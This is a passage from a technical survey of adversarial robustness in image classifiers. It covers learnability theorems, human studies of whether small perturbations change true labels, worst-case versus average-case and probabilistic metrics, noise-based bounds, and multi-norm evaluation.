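Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs. In the usual framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner gets random labeled examples and must, with high probability, produce a classifier with a low error rate. It is given a class of functions to compete with but no information about the input distribution, so a guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Two results on the robust version of this problem seem to contradict each other.

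Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that no nontrivial class of functions can be robustly learned in this framework, even if the attacker can change only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains only one function, or two functions that disagree on every input. The result holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, provided the number of examples it uses grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.

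A simple case shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the true label is the first or the second bit of the input, and those two bits are equal in all the data. A learner then can't tell from any number of examples which rule is true, and for ordinary inputs it makes no difference. But an attacker who flips the first bit makes the two rules disagree. Any answer the classifier gives is then wrong under one of them, so its risk averages at least one half over the coin toss. The full proof spreads the data over all possible inputs but makes the informative ones so rare that a sample of reasonable size would probably contain none.

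*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) proved that robustness incurs "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved this slightly earlier for the case where some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. In that case, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε, plus a small term for the required confidence, just as in ordinary learning. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. (For straight lines dividing a plane, d is 3.) The best earlier bound replaced d with a product that could be exponentially larger, up to about 20,000 for d = 10, before constants and logarithms.

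The two theorems can both be true because they use different tests. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the corrupted-instance test, defining robust error as the probability that some allowed change to an input X produces a z with h(z) ≠ Y, where Y is the label that came with X. Gourdeau's theorem uses the error-region test.

In the two-bit example, the rule "answer with the first bit" has a robust error of 1 under the corrupted-instance test, even when it is the true rule, because the attacker can always flip that bit. The rule for the second bit does no better. The 2026 theorem guarantees an error close to that of the best classifier in the class, so it is useless here, where even the best classifier is always wrong under attack. The guarantee is useful only when some classifier in the class has a low robust error. If one has no robust errors, then no allowed change of a positive example can coincide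 with an allowed change of a negative one, which is a strong form of truth proximity. The error-region test requires more of the learner, which has to know the correct labels of inputs that its data may never include.

Hanneke and Shaeiri get their result by fitting a classifier to every possible subset of the training examples and taking a majority vote of these classifiers. Fitting a single classifier to the training examples and all their allowed changes, an idealized form of adversarial training, can fail even for a class with d = 1.

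The proof removes one example at a time and checks whether the vote of classifiers fitted to the remaining data is right on every changed version of the missing example. If the vote is wrong on some changed version, at least half of the classifiers fitted without the example are wrong at that point, while every classifier fitted with it is right. Each such failure therefore shows up in the pattern of errors, and a class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of patterns. At most 60d examples can fail in this way, however large the training set is.

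These results concern the amount of data, not computing. Montasser's method needs only a limited number of subsets, but Montasser proves that for some classes this number must be as high as 2^(d+1) − 1. The theorems also have little bearing on the networks on RobustBench. In practice, adversarial training only approximates the fitting step, and both papers note that it often produces models that resist attacks on their training images but do much worse on new ones.

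For the error-region test, researchers later looked for extra assumptions or information that would make learning possible. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that conjunctions become learnable under well-behaved distributions if the number of bits the attacker can change grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Gourdeau (2023) proved in her thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can change, so 10 more bits require roughly 1,000 times as many examples.

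Gourdeau also showed that this exponential requirement remains even if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples. An oracle does help if it compares the model with the truth throughout a region around a training example and returns an input on which they differ, if there is one. The region has to be as large as the attacker's budget. For images, the oracle would have to be a person who could check every possible variation of a picture and pick out one that the model gets wrong, which nobody can do.

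### Small changes that alter the true label

Truth proximity is an assumption about images and people, so one can test it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for cases where it fails. They call the usual small-perturbation attacks sensitivity-based, because the model reacts to a change that it should ignore. In an invariance adversarial example, the model ignores a change that it should react to. Starting from a correctly classified input x, it is an input x* such that

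1. the model gives x* the same label as x,
2. people give x* a different label from x, and a real one rather than "not a digit",
3. x* lies within the budget.

The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, who did not limit the size of the change. Tramèr's group added a limit because the task is trivial without one. If a model mistakes some particular 3 for an 8, an attacker could start from any 8 and replace it with that 3.

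The error-region test counts an invariance example as a mistake, while the corrupted-instance test counts it as a success for the model. A benchmark built on the corrupted-instance test therefore rewards models for keeping the same prediction when the correct label changes.

The group worked with MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which models withstood large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to align the two. Under an L-infinity limit, they then moved every pixel as far toward the other digit as the limit allowed. Under the L0 norm, they copied only the clusters of pixels that mattered for changing the digit, about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

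Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. All the evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| Attack | Share of digits that changed for people |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
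| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A budget of 0.4 is not unusual for MNIST. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a model proven to give the test label for at least 87% of test images under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at this budget, the model still gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with people on only about 60% of them (the introduction to the paper gives 60%, the results section 63%). On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

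These figures are close to the share of digits that people still read as the original, which was 63% for the automated attack and 12% for the handmade one. The model was right on the digits whose label still held and wrong on almost all the others. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the corrupted-instance test.

Tramèr's group compared several models on just the images whose digit had changed for people, and the models without any defense did better. On the automated examples at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, which had a published robust accuracy of 60% at this budget, agreed 8% of the time. On the L0 examples, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, and a model built to resist L0 attacks agreed 38% of the time. The group also trained a series of models with PGD at increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell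 as the budget rose. Even a model trained for a budget below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

A model this unresponsive can still do well on normal test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a simple artificial task. The true class depends on one feature, which is either +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is either +1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the class, but in the cleaned-up dataset the two nearly always match. A model that uses only the second feature gets nearly every test example right, and no change of up to 0.99 can alter its answers. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature can alter the true class, and the model's answer stays the same.

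MNIST may have features like this. The number of bright pixels probably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well and is hard to change with a budget of 0.4. If so, a more varied training set should help. When the group also rotated and shifted the training digits, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

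### Why a better distance is hard to find

Norms are a crude measure of meaning, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that follows human judgment is as hard as the classification problem itself. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer to it than any input with a different label.

Suppose we have an aligned distance for handwritten digits. We can choose one example of each digit and classify a new image by finding the nearest of the ten. If the new image is a 7, the example 7 must be closer to it than the other nine, so the answer is always right. This gives a perfect classifier made from ten labeled images. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 if they don't. So anyone who can build one can build the other, and someone with a perfect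 classifier would no longer need the distance to test it.

This condition is stricter than a benchmark requires, though. An aligned distance has to order every pair of images in the input space correctly, while a benchmark only needs a budget small enough that no label changes within it. The lemma allows such a budget, and for most images one exists in any norm, but a budget that small excludes many harmless changes.

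In Goodfellow's example, an image of a 4 is closer to an image of a 9 (L2 distance 2.83) than to a noisy but readable copy of itself (4.8). If the perturbation budget is below 2.83, a model can pass the robustness test and still misclassify the noisy 4. If the budget is above 4.8, the model has to label the 9 as a 4 to pass.

The same problem affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was barely visible. Any dataset with small objects will have pictures like this, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives a more extreme example, a picture of a 6 that people see as a 5 after a single pixel changes.

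The limits are harder to pin down for CIFAR-10. Gourdeau uses its boats and dogs as an example of classes far enough apart for truth proximity to hold, in contrast with MNIST, where some digits could easily become an 8. But Tramèr's group cites a finding by Sharif and colleagues that L-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labelers. At 32/255, some of the changed images have probably lost their original class, so the 11% robust accuracy that a mid-sized network reached there may understate how well it does, or include answers that are no longer right.

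### What people see in attacked images

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller, and for years researchers assumed that it left an image's correct label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team labeled the attacked images and later the clean versions, rating their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4 also labeled the attacked images.

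The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have been right on all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

The team also counted such images directly and got a lower figure. They treated an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, most of the judges made the same wrong choice as the model, so the attack had apparently created a recognizable picture of something else. The rest were unclear. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people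 rises to 96.46%.

Three raters from the same laboratory are too few to settle the exact share, and both estimates involve choices that could change it by a few percentage points. The raters also saw only images that had fooled one unusually robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that people are more easily misled when the network under attack has been made robust. An attack at 8/255 would probably spoil fewer images against an ordinary network.

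Some further evidence suggests that the standard budget can change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at EPFL in Switzerland where the audience saw two images altered within 8/255 and chose a label for each from a short list of classes. Most people mistook the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. This is anecdotal, since it involved only two images and a short list of options, but it agrees with the larger study.

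Other attacks do not seem to change the true label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) checked this with 349 online participants, who still recognized the overwhelming majority of altered MNIST digits. Its attack changed at most about 14% of the pixels for roughly 97% of the digits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric patterns over photographs. Six people sorted 25 images at each level of difficulty into ten classes and always scored above 93%, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply from the easiest level on. The sample is small but probably large enough for such a simple question, and a check like this takes little effort to run alongside a new attack.

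All these studies treat the human answer as the truth. On that view, adversarial examples for people would be impossible, because any image that changed a person's answer would also change the right answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object that an adversarial example is supposed to cause a mistake, which is not the same as a difference from human judgment. They give the example of a model that decides whether numbers are prime, which should match arithmetic, not people's hurried guesses. Images have no comparable standard, so the researchers used the corrupted-instance test and took the human label of the clean image as the truth. They judged their changes too small to alter the true class, since people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

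Each image appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and the 38 participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates how human vision blurs away from its center. The L-infinity budget was 32/255, which is large enough to see.

People made more mistakes on the altered images than on clean ones, including 29 of 35 participants in the cat and dog sessions. To test whether the perturbation simply made images harder to read, the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation turned upside down. These caused fewer mistakes on average, although for spiders and snakes the difference was only just significant.

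The strongest evidence comes from images where neither choice was correct, such as an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. If the perturbation were only noise, people would pick "dog" half the time, but they picked it significantly more often. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the overall loss of accuracy in Elsayed's experiment at about 10%.

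Whether these people made mistakes depends on the reference answer. They did if it is the answer they would have given with more time. But the experiment also shows that a perturbation made for networks can contain something that people respond to, so it is less surprising that attacks on robust models sometimes produce a real change of class. Elsayed's images mostly kept their class for an unhurried viewer at a perturbation of 32/255, while some CIFAR-10 images lost theirs at 8/255. The difference is probably because Bartoldson's team attacked a robust model and CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels.

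Robust training seems to bring a model's judgment closer to a person's in one respect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ greatly from a starting image but produce the same response inside a network. People recognized these images much more often when they came from a robust network than from an ordinary one. This is close to the opposite of what Tramèr's group found on MNIST, but that group looked at final labels, within a budget large enough to turn one digit into another. The 2025 study looked at internal responses to photographs, where robust networks have far smaller budgets.

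Robust classifiers still don't fully match human judgment. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik and Sipper used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between two categories for these pictures. To make the comparison fair, they scored each classifier on pictures designed to make other models disagree. All four robust classifiers they compared predicted the human choices better than chance, but not as well as the majority choice of the other participants did. The same was true of another 17 models from RobustBench that had played no part in making the pictures. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs is presumably higher.

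## Worst-case attacks and average-case disturbances

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, a score has to combine many answers into one number, using either the average or the worst case. This choice arises for test inputs, for perturbations of a single input, and for kinds of perturbation, such as the different norms.

Suppose a test set has four images, each with 1,000 allowed perturbations. The model correctly classifies every perturbed version of the first two images. It misclassifies one version of the third image and 400 versions of the fourth. We can calculate four accuracies from these results.

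| | Average over images | Worst image |
|---|---|---|
| Average over perturbations | 90% | 60% |
| Worst perturbation | 50% | 0% |

Robust accuracy, as RobustBench reports it, is the 50% in the bottom left. It takes the worst perturbation of each image and then averages over the images. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, write this measure next to its average-case counterpart:

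- worst case: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]
- average case: average over (x, y) of [ average over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The symbols are the same as in the formula for adversarial training, and the outer average is the same in both lines.

A robust accuracy of 75% therefore describes an attacker who starts from a random image. An attacker who can choose the image needs only one from the other 25% and can send it every time. The worst case over images would describe this attacker better, but it would be 0% for any model that misclassifies even one clean test image. It would also depend on a single image, and *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) objects that removing this image would probably change the result. The average is more stable, but it also depends on the sample, because a test set with many images near the decision boundary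 makes the same model look less robust.

Taking the worst perturbation also discards information. In the example, the third image fails in one case out of 1,000 and the fourth in 400, but robust accuracy counts them the same. Wang and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses diseases from scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. One model might resist every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the rest. If it fails half the time on those, it is wrong on 10% of all noisy scans. A model that is right on 95% of noisy scans would be better for patients, even if an attacker could make it fail on far more scans than the first model.

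### Attackers who move second

The choice between worst-case and average-case error depends on whether the source of the disturbance can react to the model. Sensor noise and bad weather can't, so benchmarks of common image corruptions measure average-case error. An attacker who must choose a method before seeing the model can't react either, so the altered images are just another distribution of inputs. The developer can train on some of them and measure the test error on others, which gives a fair estimate of the error on future images from the same attacker.

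In the linear cat and dog classifier, an attacker who shifts each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the cat's score from 1 to 0. Suppose the developer switches to a second classifier that gives the original cat image the same score but whose weights have independent random signs. The old shifts lower the new score at about half the pixels and raise it at the other half, so the total typically changes by only 0.01. A developer who knows the pattern of shifts can also keep the first classifier and subtract the pattern from every image before classification.

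An attacker who moves second looks at the new classifier, computes a new pattern, and lowers the score by 1 again. The inputs depend on the model, so the developer can't sample them in advance from a fixed distribution, and a low error rate on past attacks is weak evidence about future ones. In the worst-case formula, the maximum is inside the average, and the attacker solves it separately for each model. If the attacker had to choose one distribution of perturbations first and the developer could then choose the best model for it, the developer's loss would never be higher and could be much lower.

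Real attacks fall between these two descriptions. Networks trained on the same data have more in common than two classifiers with random signs, so a pattern built for one may work on another. AutoAttack runs a fixed procedure on the model under test, so it adapts the perturbation to the model but not the method. A custom attack on a particular defense adapts both, which is why it sometimes finds a lower robust accuracy.

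### How far random noise has to go

The same classifier also shows why random noise is a weak attack. Its weight vector has length 1, so moving the image a distance t directly against the weights lowers the score by t. Since the cat's score is 1, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 1.

Now suppose we add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The score changes by the sum of each weight times the noise in its pixel. This sum is also Gaussian, and its standard deviation is σ because the weight vector has length 1. The classifier errs if the change is below −1, which has probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. A standard Gaussian value is below −2.33 1% of the time, so the error rate is 1% when 1/σ = 2.33, or σ = 0.43.

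The squared length of the noise is a sum of 10,000 squared values that average σ² each, so the noise has a typical length of 100σ, or 43. That is 43 times the length of the perturbation an attacker needs, yet the noise causes an error only once in a hundred tries.

| Noise per pixel (σ) | Typical length | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1 in 2,300 |
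| 0.43 | 43 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 6 |

In the first row, the noise has the same length as the attacker's perturbation, but the probability of an error is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Errors are this rare because the noise is spread over 10,000 directions, and only the part along the direction of the weights affects the answer.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. They studied how far one has to move in a random direction to change the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with d inputs, this distance is on the order of √d times the shortest distance that changes the answer in any direction. With 10,000 pixels, the factor is about 100. The factor of 43 above is smaller because it requires only one noisy image in a hundred to fail. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*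 (2015), found a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs at a tolerance of 1%. The calculation above gives 50/2.33, or about 21, for the same case.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only from combinations of m random patterns. These combinations can capture about √(m/d) of the length of the weight vector, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker would. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10. This attacker is therefore much closer to the worst case than to random noise, and on a large photograph a perturbation ten times the minimum size may still be invisible.

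For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires nearly flat decision boundaries. Fawzi's group measures curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, so a smaller ball means more curvature. The permitted curvature is proportional to m/d, which makes the condition strictest for purely random noise. They tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d/100 to d/4. On average, the distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. They also hid the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph at various sizes and positions, too faintly to see, and a network labeled the result a pineapple.

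### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the same formula in the other direction. If a linear model makes errors at a rate μ (below one half) under noise of standard deviation σ, the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, whatever the number of inputs. With three inputs, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so an error at 0.23 is no surprise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and the noise has a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than the typical noisy image.

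Real networks are not linear, so Ford's group checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. They tested networks trained normally and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without assuming strange decision boundaries, since they are about as far away as the errors in noise would suggest.

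One of their pictures shows a limit of this argument. They added noise with a length of about 31 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies as miniature poodles. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But another search found a point at only 0.024 that the network labeled an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies as indris, so the boundary around this panda is probably not flat in every direction.

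The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a guarantee that holds for a boundary of any shape. If noisy copies of an image land in a set of errors with probability μ, again below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same distance as in the linear formula because, of all the sets with a given probability, a half-space, which has a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy copies near it.

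This theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. Imagine a network with 10,000 inputs that is right everywhere within a distance of 30 of a photograph and wrong on 1% of the noisy copies at a distance of about 43. Half of the noisy copies then have an error within a distance of 1, although the photograph has none within 30. Something like this can happen in practice. Ford's group found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Extending the result from noisy images to clean ones therefore depends on the measurements, which support it for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in the study.

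The theorem also shows that a robust network must make very few errors in noise. For half of the CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 (RobustBench's L2 budget) from the nearest error, the network can misclassify at most one noisy image in 3.5 million. Finding no errors in a thousand noisy copies is therefore little evidence that a network meets this requirement. Training on noise doesn't bring the error rate close to this level. When Ford's group trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

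Noise is still useful as a quick check on a claimed defense. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that only hid the gradient from attackers, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image, and found that none improved accuracy in noise. Adversarial training and training on noise each improved both kinds of robustness, though adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more and noise training increased accuracy in noise more. A defense that improves only accuracy under attack is suspect, although the MNIST network shows that this check can wrongly flag a defense that works.

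### A bound for every classifier

Diochnos and colleagues proved a bound under the error-region test described earlier. It holds for any classifier and any true labels when the inputs are random n-bit strings. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then for large n an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by changing fewer than 1.17√n bits per string, and to 99% by changing 2.34√n. For every n, 1.52√n and 3.04√n bits are enough to reach the same error rates.

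With 10,000 bits, 1.17√n is 117 bits. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1% of strings have fewer than 4,884. If the classifier is wrong on exactly those strings, an attacker who starts from a typical string with 5,000 ones has to change about 116 of them to zeros to reach an error, which is close to the 117 bits. A theorem that Lawrence Harper published in 1966 implies that no other error region of this size is harder to reach.

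Training a classifier until its error rate is 10,000 times lower only about doubles the number of changes an attacker needs. By the same calculation, the attacker needs about 238 changes instead of 117 when the classifier is wrong on one string in a million.

These bounds need not hold for natural images, as Diochnos and colleagues stress. The proof depends on random strings being spread out so that no set containing 1% of them is far from the rest. Images may be distributed quite differently. If 99% of inputs were in one cluster and 1% in another, 5,000 bits away, a classifier could misclassify the whole small cluster and its surroundings, yet no attacker could reach an error from the large cluster by changing a few hundred bits. The bounds might carry over if a smooth generator could turn random strings into natural images, because a small change to the string would then make only a small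 change to the image. Ford's group avoids the problem by adding the noise themselves, so they know its distribution exactly.

Even for random strings, the bound has two other limits. It proves that a harmful change exists but gives no efficient way to find it, and Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists. The change is also not always small in the sense of the narrow definition. For a black-and-white digit with 784 pixels, 1.17√n is 33 pixels, while Tramèr's group changed about 26 on average when trying to turn one digit into another.

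### Measures between the average and the worst case

Averaging over perturbations can hide a rare but serious error, while the worst case can be a perturbation that would never occur by accident. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that most people probably want something in between. For each input, they raise the loss under each perturbation to a power q, average the results, and take the q-th root. This gives the average loss when q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows.

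Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations, of which 99 give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 5. Raising each loss to the power q, averaging the results and taking the q-th root gives 0.15 at q = 1, 0.51 at q = 2, 3.2 at q = 10 and 4.8 at q = 100. This measure also works for Gaussian noise, where taking the maximum loss makes no sense because the noise can in principle be arbitrarily large.

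A low value at a high q limits the share of perturbations that cause errors. A misclassified input has a true-label probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. If the measure is 0.3 at q = 10, at most (0.3/0.69)¹⁰, or about 0.02%, of perturbations can cause errors. But the measure is hard to compute at high q because it depends on rare perturbations that random sampling misses. Rice's group starts from random perturbations and moves step by step toward ones with higher loss. This gives much better estimates than plain sampling, but not a proven bound.

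Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead set a tolerance for errors. An input passes at a tolerance of 1% if at most 1% of its random perturbations cause an error, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. To train for this, they draw random perturbations of each image and minimize the average loss over the worst few percent of them. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in L-infinity.

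| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under random perturbation | Share passing at 1% tolerance | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training has the best score at 1% tolerance but does slightly worse than ordinary training under attack. A model that passes on 88.55% of images can be wrong under attack on more than 99% of them, because the attacker needs only one perturbation that causes an error and the tolerance permits millions. Probabilistic training leads adversarial training at 1% tolerance mainly because its clean accuracy is higher. Its pass rate is about 94% of its clean accuracy, compared with 98% for the adversarially trained model.

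Robey and colleagues study classifiers that are allowed to fail on a small fraction of perturbations, called the tolerance. For two classes with Gaussian data in d dimensions and an L2 budget, they prove that the gap in ordinary accuracy to the best possible classifier shrinks like 1/√d at any tolerance above zero, but stays constant at zero tolerance. Their formula for the best linear classifier shows that the gap shrinks because the classifier loses most of its protection against an attacker. With 3,072 inputs, being right on 99% of the perturbations of length up to epsilon has the same effect on this classifier as being right on all perturbations of length up to about 4% of epsilon. A tolerance of one in a million raises this only to about 9%.

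A fixed tolerance also separates nearly identical cases. If it is 1%, an input fails when 1.01% of perturbations cause errors and passes when 0.99% do. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies a graded loss, which is the share of harmful perturbations divided by the tolerance, capped at 1. At a tolerance of 1%, an input with a share of 0.5% has a loss of 0.5. With losses of this kind, a classifier that does well on enough training data will also do well on new data. This can fail for the worst-case loss, even in simple classes of classifiers, as the previous section described.

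To use probabilistic robustness as a guarantee, one has to estimate it from samples. If 300 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all perturbations do, because a share of 1% would produce at least one error in 95% of such tests. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million do takes about three million error-free samples per image. *Get Global Guarantees* argues that the resulting claim is hard to interpret because it is a probability about a probability, and that someone must justify both a tolerance and a confidence level. It proposes replacing these with a measure based on hypothesis tests. The same paper also describes a gap in worst-case scores, since formal proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy that is often far below the upper bound from attacks.

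In the 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey still aims for robustness to most perturbations rather than all. This is reasonable for a camera or a medical scanner, where nobody is choosing the noise. Wang's group also states explicitly that their average-case risk complements worst-case risk rather than replacing it.

### Several norms at once

Most robust accuracies are measured under one norm, so they don't show how accurate the model is when the attacker uses another. Besides L2 and L-infinity, recent tests often include L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

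| Image | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct |
| B | correct | correct | wrong |
| C | correct | wrong | correct |
| D | correct | wrong | wrong |
| E | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The average accuracy over the norms is 60%, and the accuracy for the worst norm is 40%. But an attacker who can pick the norm separately for each image succeeds on every image except A, leaving a union accuracy of 20%. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can never be higher than the lowest accuracy for a single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines "union" robustness as the average of the L-infinity and L2 scores, which would be 70% here.

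Union accuracies are low even for models trained to resist several norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, its method reaches 39.65%, compared with 73.58% accuracy on clean images.

Models trained for a single norm are much less robust to attacks in another. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard against attacks in all three norms. Compared with the L-infinity score alone, robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average over the norms and 23.5 points lower for the worst norm. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 23.5 as the gap between the average and the worst norm, which is 11.2.) The models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The largest L1 budget in the test was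 10, which lets an attacker change ten color values from 0 to 1, whereas training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.03.

The size of these drops depends on the budgets, since there is no rule for matching an L1 budget to 8/255 in L-infinity. Talluri also used only one L1 attack and took the lowest single-norm score as the worst case, so stronger attacks or a true union accuracy would give lower results. A 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which Talluri cites, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the most damaging of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A worst-case score depends on which kinds of perturbation are included, and adding another kind can lower it but never raise it.

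## The broad definition: any input designed to cause a mistake

The broad definition drops the list of allowed perturbations that every worst-case score depends on, so an attacker can even build the input from scratch. The attacker still acts only through the input to a trained model. Goodfellow therefore separates adversarial examples from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and from model theft, where the attacker copies a model by studying its answers.

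### Three choices behind the definition

Goodfellow helped OpenAI word the definition in 2017, and in the 2018 lecture he explained three choices behind it.

The attacker doesn't have to make a small change or start from an existing image. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag with his phone, and a leading image-recognition model gave the picture a single tag, "material". It tagged a blurred copy "still life photography", so it could handle pictures of this general kind, and the bag had probably caused the mistake. His family wasn't sure about the apple either, though they could tell it was fruit and guessed apple first. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

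Another reason Elsayed and colleagues allow visible changes is that any change that alters a person's answer also alters what that person perceives. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for people, however easy people were to fool.

A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, which human perception only approximates. People misjudge things and fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow would like models to be harder to fool than people are. If human perception were the standard, a test would mark such a model wrong whenever it answered correctly where an illusion fools people. For some tasks, such as malware detection, people's impressions hardly matter, because a file is malware if it does harm.

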